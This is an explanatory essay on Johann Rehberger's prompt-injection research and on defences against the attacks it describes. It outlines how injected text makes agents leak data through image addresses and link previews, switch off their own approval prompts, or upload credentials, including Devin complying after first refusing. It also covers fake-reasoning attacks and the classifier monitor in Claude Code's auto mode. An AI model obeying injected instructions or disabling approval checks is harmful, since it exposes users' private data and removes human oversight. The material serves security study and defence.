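# Johann Rehberger on prompt injection and the normalization of deviance in AI

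## Why does Rehberger say that prompt injection has no reliable fix?

Johann Rehberger is a security researcher who publishes as "wunderwuzzi" on his blog, Embrace The Red. He works in offensive security, attacking systems to find their weaknesses before someone hostile does. He has set up several teams for this work, according to *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides for his talk at the Chaos Communication Congress that December. Since 2023 he has reported flaws in products built on large language models (LLMs), programs that continue text and, in products, answer questions or choose actions. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, called him "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today" in August 2026.

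Prompt injection is an attack in which text placed in a model's input changes what the model does, against the wishes of its user or developer. The security company Preamble reported it to OpenAI in May 2022, and it got its name that September. Rehberger says that nobody has a reliable way to stop it, so engineers should build software that treats all LLM output as untrusted.

### One string of text

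When a user asks an email assistant to "summarize today's mail," the application fetches the messages and joins them with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request into a single string before the model runs. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this string also contains the model's earlier replies and private reasoning, next to whatever page or message a tool has just fetched. The model has no other information except what it learned in training.

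Providers use special markers, which users normally cannot type, to label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, the model or an outside tool. They train the model to rank the developer above the user and to treat tool text only as information. But the markers are part of the input, and no separate mechanism enforces them. The model has learned a tendency to follow them, which other text in the input can override. If an email the model reads contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out.

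In *AI Injections*, published on Embrace the Red in 2023, Rehberger distinguished two ways that injected text reaches a model. In direct injection, the user types it, usually to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, a third party leaves it in a web page, email or file that the model later processes, and the victim is a user who asked only for a summary. Most of his work concerns indirect injection.

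Jailbreaking, a related idea, means getting a model to break its maker's rules, for instance by persuading it to give forbidden advice. Direct injection can be used for this, but Rehberger noted that most jailbreaks target the model itself and involve no injection. Strictly speaking, injection requires an application that combines text from different sources. An application that never passes outside text to its model is therefore not vulnerable to indirect injection, though few useful assistants could work that way.

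### The missing slot

The same post compared prompt injection to SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites since the 1990s and is named for the language programs use to query databases. In both cases, Rehberger wrote, a system takes in untrusted data without considering that the data might change how the system operates. But he already saw that the comparison was limited, because the obvious remedy, keeping code and data apart, is "very difficult in the way LLMs work." So he also compared prompt injection to social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people into doing what the attacker wants. That comparison suggests prompt injection may be harder to eliminate than SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent, since nobody knows how to make a workforce immune to deception.

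By the end of 2024, Rehberger had come to the more pessimistic view. In *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), he wrote that developers can follow precise guidance to prevent SQL injection, but that no such guidance exists for prompt injection, which "currently does not have a deterministic fix." A deterministic fix would work every time by design, whatever the attacker writes.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders by name. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a database command, and a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can thereby rewrite the command. A careful program sends two separate things:

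```
Command:  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
Value:    (whatever the visitor typed)
```

This is a parameterized query. The question mark is a slot for data. The database works out what the command means without looking at the value, then compares the value with the names in the table. If the visitor types SQL, the database searches for a customer with a very odd name. Now take the email assistant:

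```
Summarize this email for the user: (whatever the sender wrote)
```

A prompt has no separate slot for untrusted text such as an email. The developer can put quotation marks around the email or add a warning not to obey it, but these are more words in the same string, and the sender also writes part of that string.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre now makes the same contrast. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He thinks the SQL comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web engineers to assume that prompt injection has a similar fix. An LLM, he argues, only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Filters that look for attacks, training that favors real instructions, and markings around the data all try to add a distinction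 between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one.

He prefers to start from the "confused deputy," an older term for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and says designers should therefore limit the damage and keep LLMs out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His post carries weight as the view of a national technical authority, but it is weaker as independent confirmation because it ends by thanking Rehberger for discussions.

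### Why a tool call counts as output

If outside text can steer a model, and no test reliably reveals when it has, then an attacker might have shaped any output that follows outside text. Rehberger had reached this conclusion by 2023, in Embrace the Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*. He explained that the harm a hostile reply can do depends on where the software puts it. For example, it might run as a script in the reader's browser if placed in a web page, and it becomes SQL injection if placed in a database query.

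His less obvious example came from chat programs, many of which automatically visit any link in a conversation to show a preview. A hijacked model can write a link whose address includes a summary of the conversation. The preview request delivers that summary to whoever runs the linked site, before anyone clicks. This is data exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

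A tool call is text, even though it results in an action. The model writes the name of a tool and its settings in an agreed format, and ordinary software parses the text and does what it specifies, such as opening a page, running a command, or sending an email. An agent is an LLM connected to tools in this way, so it passes untrusted text to programs that act on it. Rehberger's rule therefore matters more for agents than for chatbots, though the reasoning is the same.

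In 2023, Rehberger made an exception for chats that contain nothing an attacker controls, where he thought the impact was probably limited. This exception applies to fewer cases as agents browse, read email and open other people's code.

### What he found in real products

*Trust No AI* groups 16 scenarios, drawn mainly from Rehberger's own research, by the three properties security teams traditionally protect. Eight concern confidentiality, five integrity and three availability.

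The most common confidentiality flaw resembles the link preview. The application displays an image from an address that the model has written, and the address contains private data. Rehberger lists 11 products in which he found and reported this flaw, including ChatGPT, Claude, Bing Chat and Google Bard. He also demonstrated an integrity flaw, in which text in a Google document could make the built-in AI produce a scam message urging the user to call a phone number. In his examples of availability flaws, an email could make Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarize it, and a false memory planted in ChatGPT could make it refuse all further answers.

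The vendors' fixes illustrate Rehberger's thesis better than the attacks do, because each one limits what a model can do with injected text without stopping the model from following it. OpenAI restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT would load images. Amazon stopped displaying links in one of its assistants. OpenAI removed a plug-in that an injected page could use to make private code repositories public. When the harm lies in the words themselves, vendors have no such capability to remove. Rehberger reported the Google Docs flaw in June 2023, and it was still open when he wrote the paper. He observed that for harms of this kind, vendors had settled on a notice that AI makes mistakes.

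In August 2025 he published a finding almost daily under the title "The Month of AI Bugs." Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, which name 15 products, most of them coding agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules. In the last post, he demonstrated a virus that could spread between code repositories through developers' coding agents.

Some vendors responded quickly to Rehberger's reports. By the dates in his slides, Anthropic reported a fix for a data leak in Claude Code 11 days after he disclosed it, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 12 days to fix a flaw in Amazon Q Developer that let an attacker run commands. On August 12, Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot that had allowed injected text to make the agent edit its own settings and switch off the approval prompts. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from October,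 acknowledged his findings in two products. According to a copy republished by OffSeq, a security-alert service, the updated versions require the developer's explicit confirmation before running the risky commands. Here too, the vendor blocked the action but did not prevent the injection.

Other reports led to no confirmed fix. Rehberger told Cognition, the maker of Devin, about several flaws in April 2025, and more than 120 days later it had not answered his questions about a fix. *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace the Red, describes how Google's Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible characters. He first reported this in February 2024, and his slides from December 2025 still list it as unaddressed in the models themselves.

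Rehberger has published dates for individual flaws but no overall count of fixed and unfixed ones. The conference paper on the project, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports more than two dozen vulnerabilities in total and describes responses that ranged from a rapid fix to no fix. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 posts and noticed that the unfixed flaws were mostly ones where a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

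Much of the August series is better evidence that vendors left out known precautions than that the underlying weakness has no cure. The record shows that the problem was widespread and that competent companies kept shipping products with it. It gives no success rate, because one skilled attacker chose the targets and published what worked. Some of the failures were also ordinary engineering mistakes. AWS showed that a missing approval prompt can be fixed, and the flaw in an Anthropic file server was caused by a faulty check on folder names.

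### The AI Kill Chain

Rehberger calls this pattern the AI Kill Chain: prompt injection, then a confused deputy, then automatic tool invocation. Embrace the Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* demonstrates it on Devin, an agent that can take on a programming job and finish it unsupervised. While doing research, Devin visited a web page containing text that redirected it (the injection). Devin had legitimate access to the files on its machine and to a tool that makes a program reachable from the internet, and it used both for the attacker (the deputy). Nobody had to approve the step (the automatic invocation), and the files ended up at a public address. Devin had refused Rehberger's first attempts, but a less direct approach worked, which is roughly what one would expect if its resistance was a learned tendency.

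The harm needs all three links, so breaking any one prevents it. Since Rehberger thinks nobody can reliably break the injection link, he focuses his advice on breaking the other two, for example by asking for approval through a channel the model cannot influence.

### Do the role markers work?

The markers that label each part of the input seem to provide the missing slot for outside text. A model that reliably recognized text as coming from an outside tool could disregard any order in it, however the attacker phrased it. Ye and colleagues measured whether models do recognize where text came from.

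The researchers built "role probes", simple classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. To train them, they wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five markers in turn, so the probes could learn only the marker's effect. They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% when the researchers relabeled the entire conversation as the user's words. The model was assigning roles by the style of the text when it should have used the markers. Across four open models, text in a user's style that carried the outside-tool marker still scored between 76% and 88% as user text.

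The researchers used this finding in an attack. They had another model write fake reasoning in the target's style and added it to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models that had refused nearly all such requests complied about 60% of the time, and absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. When the researchers had the fake reasoning reworded to keep its argument but remove its mannerisms, average success fell from 61% to 10%. The argument and the marker were the same, so the drop is evidence that the attack worked mostly because of the style. This doesn't provide a defense, since an attacker chooses the wording.

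A further experiment more closely resembled Rehberger's cases. An agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. The researchers kept the command the same and tested 212 variations of the text that introduced it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent followed the command 2% of the time when the probe rated it least like user text and 70% of the time when the probe rated it most like user text.

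The cause is less certain than these numbers make it seem. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the work on one model with 16 harmful prompts and got results in the same direction. But he could not show that the quantity the probe measures drives the model's behavior. Pushing the model's internal state along the probe's direction changed little, and stronger interventions did no better than random ones of the same size. One of the paper's authors replied that the probe measures a downstream sign of role confusion and was never meant as a way to control it. He also conceded that rewording changes many things at once, which makes the 61-to-10 result harder to interpret than the experiment with the fixed command. In a plain-language account from June 2026, Ye and colleagues add that leading closed models can now mostly resist the fake-reasoning attack, apparently because they have learned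 to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, including their own.

Even with those caveats, the paper improves on the usual explanation. David C's statement that LLMs make no distinction between data and instructions is too strong. The probes found clean boundaries between roles in normal conversation, so the models do represent who is speaking. But they infer the speaker largely from evidence that an attacker can forge.

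### None known, or none possible?

A fix in Rehberger's sense would do for prompts what parameterized queries do for databases. It would guarantee, for every possible input, that outside text can inform the answer but not determine the task. A low failure rate falls short of this guarantee because attackers can retry. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

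Rehberger claimed in 2024 that no such guarantee "currently" exists. David C thinks it "very possible" that there will never be one. Neither offers a proof. The argument from next-token prediction is a good reason for pessimism about models as companies now build them, but it does not rule out that a different design could solve the problem. Ye and colleagues treat separating roles cleanly as an open research problem.

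Even perfect role markers would leave a harder problem, because some agents get their assignments from outside text. Google's Jules starts work when someone tags a GitHub issue, a note that describes a bug or requests a change to shared code. In Rehberger's demonstration, the issue contained one request that the user could see and another that the user could not. If Jules ignored every instruction in the issue, it would be safe but unable to do the task. If it follows some of them, it has to judge which ones the user would endorse, and no marker carries that information. For agents like this, "none is possible" seems plausible to the extent that the guarantee must come from the model alone. It looks too strong for a program that only summarizes documents and never needs to follow instructions in them.

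Rehberger's rule that engineers should treat model output as untrusted applies whether or not someone eventually finds a fix. Anyone shipping an agent today has to build it around existing models, and prompt injection has no known fix.

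## What safeguards does he recommend, and how well do they work?

Rehberger's safeguards rest on a principle he stated most plainly in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red in December 2025: engineers must apply security controls "downstream of LLM output." In practice, this means using ordinary code to check the model's output before anything acts on it. An attacker can persuade a model to ignore a rule in its instructions, but a program that opens only approved addresses will reject all others, whatever text led to the request.

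For the same reason, he doesn't credit vendors for a model's refusals. In the November 2025 Embrace The Red post *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he called them "suggestions, and not a security boundary."

### One leak, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarize a document from outside the company. The assistant can also search her email, which includes the price her firm plans to bid for a contract. The document contains hidden instructions to look up that price and put it in the address of an image.

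The chat program loads the image automatically, as it would a link preview, and the stranger who runs the site reads the bid in the server's log without the employee having clicked anything. Rehberger demonstrated this kind of leak on Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a comment or advertisement on a web page was enough to steal other data from the same page.

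| Step | What can break the chain here |
|---|---|
| The model reads the hostile document and follows it | Nothing reliable |
| The model searches the email and finds the bid | Least privilege (no email access during this task), or human confirmation of the search |
| The model writes an image address containing the bid | Nothing reliable, since this is only more text |
| The chat program turns the address into an image | A rule against images from untrusted sites, or output encoding, which leaves the address as plain text |
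| The browser requests the image | A content security policy that does not list the stranger's site |
| The request leaves for the internet | Network limits, if the program runs in a sandbox |

Most of the safeguards act late in an attack. Rehberger explained why in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up of a 2026 talk about Microsoft's Copilot assistants. He used Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant has the first two by design, and he thinks the outward channel is the only part a vendor can realistically control.

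### Images and link previews

The bluntest safeguard is never to load images from sites the developer does not trust. This stops the leak above, but it also blocks legitimate images.

Rehberger reported in April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through the images it loaded. OpenAI wanted to keep displaying images, so that December it made the ChatGPT website check each image address with an OpenAI server before loading it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* found that small amounts of data still got out and that the iPhone app did not make the check. Rehberger suggested moving the check to the server, where one fix would cover every app.

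OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a better version. ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address with a newly added bid at the end should fail this check, and ChatGPT then tries another site or warns the user. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor elsewhere and strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

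In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called this "a significant improvement." He still expects small leaks, because the choice of which public pages to open can carry a little information. He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know the check exists and will ship features without it.

Link previews are easier to deal with. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explains that Slack fetches a preview of any link an app posts unless the developer changes two settings. Changing them removes only the preview, so this is probably the best trade-off on his list. A user can still click on a malicious link.

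### Output encoding and content security policies

Output encoding converts characters that a browser or terminal would treat as a command into characters it only displays. In his 2024 paper, Rehberger cited DeepSeek's chat site, where missing encoding let an attacker take over a user's account. The encoding has to suit the destination, such as a web page or a terminal. It removes some formatting, and it doesn't stop false statements in plain words or block images the program displays on purpose.

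A content security policy is a list that a website sends to the browser of the places a page may load things from. Microsoft's 2023 fix for Bing Chat appeared to rely on a policy that allowed images from only four of the company's own addresses. The browser enforces the policy, so nothing the model writes can change it.

The weak point of such a policy is its list of allowed sites. The email app Superhuman allowed images from Google's documents site, which also hosts Google Forms. Forms stores whatever someone sends it, so an injected email could submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form, as Willison (2026) recounted in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. In Copilot, Rehberger found that the policy differed from one Microsoft site to the next and was often too permissive. He used the gaps to extract a user's email, and Microsoft finished fixing them in March 2026,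 more than four months after his report. Even a good policy needs continual upkeep, and it blocks anything missing from the list, including content users want.

### Least privilege

Rehberger has recommended least privilege since 2023. For example, he advised against giving OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, access to a primary email account and suggested using separate accounts for experiments. Withholding access to the primary account prevents a hijacked agent from leaking the email in it.

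An agent with narrow permissions can still leak data. Anthropic once published a connector that let agents post to Slack, and a company could restrict it to a single private channel. Even there, an agent posting unsupervised could send data out of the company through a link, because the connector left link previews on, according to Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* (2025). Anthropic had already stopped maintaining the connector and planned no patch, though people were still downloading it about 14,000 times a week.

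While testing Antigravity, Rehberger considered a compromise in which read-only tools would run automatically and a person would approve only tools that destroy something or reach the outside world. He then warned that read-only tools can also leak data. A tool that fetches a web page changes nothing on the user's machine, but the address it requests can contain the user's data, which whoever runs the site can then read.

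Rehberger advises keeping keys away from the agent altogether. Short-lived credentials, an idea that comes more from Anthropic than from him, limit how long a stolen key is useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how the company's desktop agent, Cowork, uses both safeguards. The user's main credentials stay outside the agent's isolated environment, which receives a token with reduced permissions for that session only. An attacker who hijacks the agent can still misuse that token until it expires or someone revokes it.

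The drawback of least privilege is that someone has to predict what access a task will need. An agent with too little access stops partway through, and it is then tempting to give it access to everything.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI now offers several of these restrictions in an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. It introduced the setting for organizations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on June 4. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the setting "deterministically disables" tools that an attacker could use to extract data. With it on, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also limits images in replies and turns off file downloads, long research tasks and agent mode.

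Lockdown Mode puts Rehberger's principle into a mainstream product, and OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes its gaps. Hostile text in a saved page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workspaces that a company manages, it doesn't automatically switch off connected apps, and OpenAI advises administrators against letting those apps write anything where an outsider might see it. Even for data theft, OpenAI says Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee protection.

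The setting removes much of what makes ChatGPT useful as an agent. OpenAI says most users do not need it, so most will presumably go without its protection.

### Does human confirmation work?

Human confirmation can help because a person can notice that summarizing a document shouldn't require sending an email. In 2023, Rehberger's advice for risky applications was to "always consider human review." On Embrace the Red, he gave the example of his own command-line assistant, which by default showed each command and left the user to run it. The next year he added that the program should show what it is about to do and which data are involved before it acts.

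Real products often fell short of that. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* (February 2025) describes three checks in OpenAI's agent, which could prompt the user to watch, ask a question in the chat, or stop and show a separate warning. The best warning explained exactly what was about to happen, but most were generic. Operator usually requested confirmation before pressing a submit button but rarely before typing, so Rehberger was able to obtain private profile data through a web page that transmitted text as it was typed. He considered such checks necessary and accepted that an agent that has to keep stopping for permission isn't autonomous.

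Anthropic has since published much less favorable evidence. Users of its coding agent Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts according to the May 2026 article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. The settings people choose are stronger evidence, since a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether.

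To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the dangerous command. Auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

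Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them, so this kind of human review would have added almost no protection even as a second check after the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, since a model graded the sessions and users of the two modes may have been doing different work.

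Anthropic chose the comparison, and it was defending its own decision to make auto mode the default. The testers may have been less careful because none of their own code was at stake, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The larger limitation is that the study measured how testers handled one bad command in a stream of routine prompts. It did not measure how they would handle a rare prompt asking, in plain language, for permission to send a salary file to an unfamiliar address.

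People may review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they spot a danger, but the higher rate suggests that they read plans. OpenAI uses confirmation more sparingly in ChatGPT's agent, which pauses before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

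Willison found the case against constant prompts convincing. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that an 89% block rate lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The study is strong evidence against using frequent approval prompts as a security boundary, but it leaves open whether a few well-written ones would work.

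### From approval to isolation

Rehberger has moved in a similar direction. In his December 2025 slides, he told engineers to treat agents as potential malicious insiders, enforce real boundaries and protect their secrets. In the Copilot write-up, he advised readers to assume a breach and "put the AI in an actual box." By August 2026, after testing auto mode, he recommended running unattended coding agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, restricting their outgoing network traffic, monitoring them, and keeping home folders, login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach. Willison (2026) quoted these recommendations in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

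Human approval is not among those items, partly because they concern unattended agents, which have nobody to approve their actions. As late as November 2025, he was still telling Antigravity users to turn on manual approvals, and least privilege has been on his list from the start. But his emphasis has clearly shifted from checking each action to limiting what any action can do.

A sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out any secret file it can read, while one with open file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. NVIDIA adds that the operating system should enforce the limits, because coding agents write and run their own programs, and the agent's software can't monitor or control what a program does once it starts.

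Isolation can stop some attacks that approval can't, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher posing as a helpful colleague persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, checking whether the action matched the user's wishes could not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

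Isolation also has gaps. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. As with Superhuman, approving a site meant approving everything a visitor could do there. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second filter that accepts only the session's own token. A hijacked agent can still damage any files inside its sandbox.

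Sandboxing has considerable drawbacks. A coding agent with no network access can't look up documentation or download the packages it needs. Anthropic's most isolated option, a temporary container on its own servers, has no access to the user's files. When Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, any failure at startup made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that handles conversation with the user back outside. But sandboxing can also make work smoother. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which should leave people less tired when one does appear.

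Monitoring is the least developed item on the August list. Rehberger complained that Microsoft had turned on long-term memory in Copilot by default without audit logs, so a company could not trace what an injected document had stored there. Logs take storage and staff time, and may not help much after a theft. Anthropic notes that once hostile text has made an agent leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. The virtual machine around Cowork made monitoring harder because it blocked the security software companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterward but can't watch the agent live.

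## Have stronger models and new defences overtaken his view?

Models have become much harder to hijack since Rehberger began writing about them, and in some 2026 tests no attack succeeded. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browsing agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack worked in any of them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had done so well on the usual robustness tests that it trained another model to look for new weaknesses. If the attacks no longer work, a user might reasonably ask why the lack of a guarantee matters.

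### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers that auto mode adds to the model's own resistance. The first is a detector that scans whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a file, before the agent reads it. If the material looks like a hijacking attempt, the agent still receives it, but the detector attaches a warning to be suspicious and keep to what the user asked for.

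The second layer checks actions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is also an LLM. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves the user again.

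The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no web pages, file contents or explanations from the agent. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address. That instruction can't mislead the classifier, which never receives it. The classifier receives only the user's request for a bug fix and the agent's attempt to send passwords to a stranger. To succeed, an attacker has to evade the detector and then steer the agent into an action that looks like something the user wanted.

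### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each on every model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex's comparable mode, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. OpenAI had released a new version of that mode by the time Anthropic published the results.

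Trajectory Labs also ran the models with these protections switched off. Attacks then succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models. The Claude figure is about two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is impressive evidence about the Claude models but gives little evidence about what auto mode adds to them.

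A public challenge supports the same conclusion. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and a secret file, then invited readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News to extract the secret. Willison (2026) recounted in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that nobody had succeeded after about 6,000 emails. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its security instructions were about 15 lines long.

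However, the conditions favored the defense. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), an account of the first 4,000 emails, describes how the assistant began skipping messages it considered obvious attacks. By about the 500th email, it had written in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. An assistant that receives one hostile message among a hundred ordinary ones gets no such hint. Most senders also tried only once, and Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous.

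Results from autumn 2026 are good for the best models and uneven across the rest. The security company Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in attacking AI agents, built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that attacks on this benchmark succeed 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% with 15. For the best model from another company, the success rate after 15 attempts is 9.2%, and for most it is between 24% and 53%. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 97.13% for resisting indirect injection, a failure rate of nearly 3% on OpenAI's own test.

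Other testers' attacks still succeed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security and has a commercial reason to find such attacks, much as Anthropic has one to report that there are none.

### What do these figures prove?

At a success rate of 0.09%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰). The attacker can make those attempts by sending one email to 1,000 inboxes.

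Real attempts aren't independent, though, so simple repetition is less effective than the formula suggests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attempts against the model succeeded on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. If attempts were independent, 100 tries at that rate would produce at least one success 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Presumably some scenarios were easy to exploit and others very hard, and repetition doesn't help much in the hard ones.

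The same point weakens the result of zero in 720. As a statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a success, which is about 0.4% for 720 trials. But ten runs of one scenario resemble each other far more than ten different attacks do. If the test contained only 72 independent trials, the upper limit is about 4%. Even that assumes that future attackers will draw from the same pool of attacks, and they have good reason to try others.

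Trajectory Labs used attacks optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the newer models never faced an attacker who adapted to their responses. Gray Swan took 2,679 successful attacks from one of its competitions and tried them on all 13 models involved. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Attacks developed on an older model may therefore be a poor guide to what someone could do after weeks of work on Opus 5.

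Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6, the model that kept Irarrázaval's secret, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Fable 5.1 resists attacks much better, but its remaining failures are also mostly in screen-based work.

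In his posts tagged “prompt-injection,” Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He agreed that the labs' training has made attacks much harder, but he still would not deploy a system where one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what happens when attackers study a defense. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses, two against jailbreaking and the rest mainly against prompt injection. The original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

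For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat it. Their automated attacks all ran in a loop that proposed some text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result, and used the score to write something better. In one version an LLM rewrote the most promising candidates, and in another the researchers trained the attacking model on its successes. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

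| Kind of defense | What happened when attackers adapted |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt, such as marking trusted text or repeating the user's request | Success rose from as little as 1% to above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | For one such model, success rose from 2% to 96% |
| A separate detector that screens text | Above 90% for three detectors, 71% for the fourth |
| A hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | For one such test, 76% without knowledge of the defense and 95% with it |

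On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario.

The researchers gave attackers generous computing power and, in some tests, let them see how confident a detector was. They used older models and did not test auto mode, so their results can't show how often auto mode would fail. But they do show that a near-zero score against fixed attacks had been almost useless for predicting how these defenses would cope with a determined opponent. Anthropic accepts the general point. It warns in its September system card that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security," and it also runs tests in which the attacker refines each attempt.

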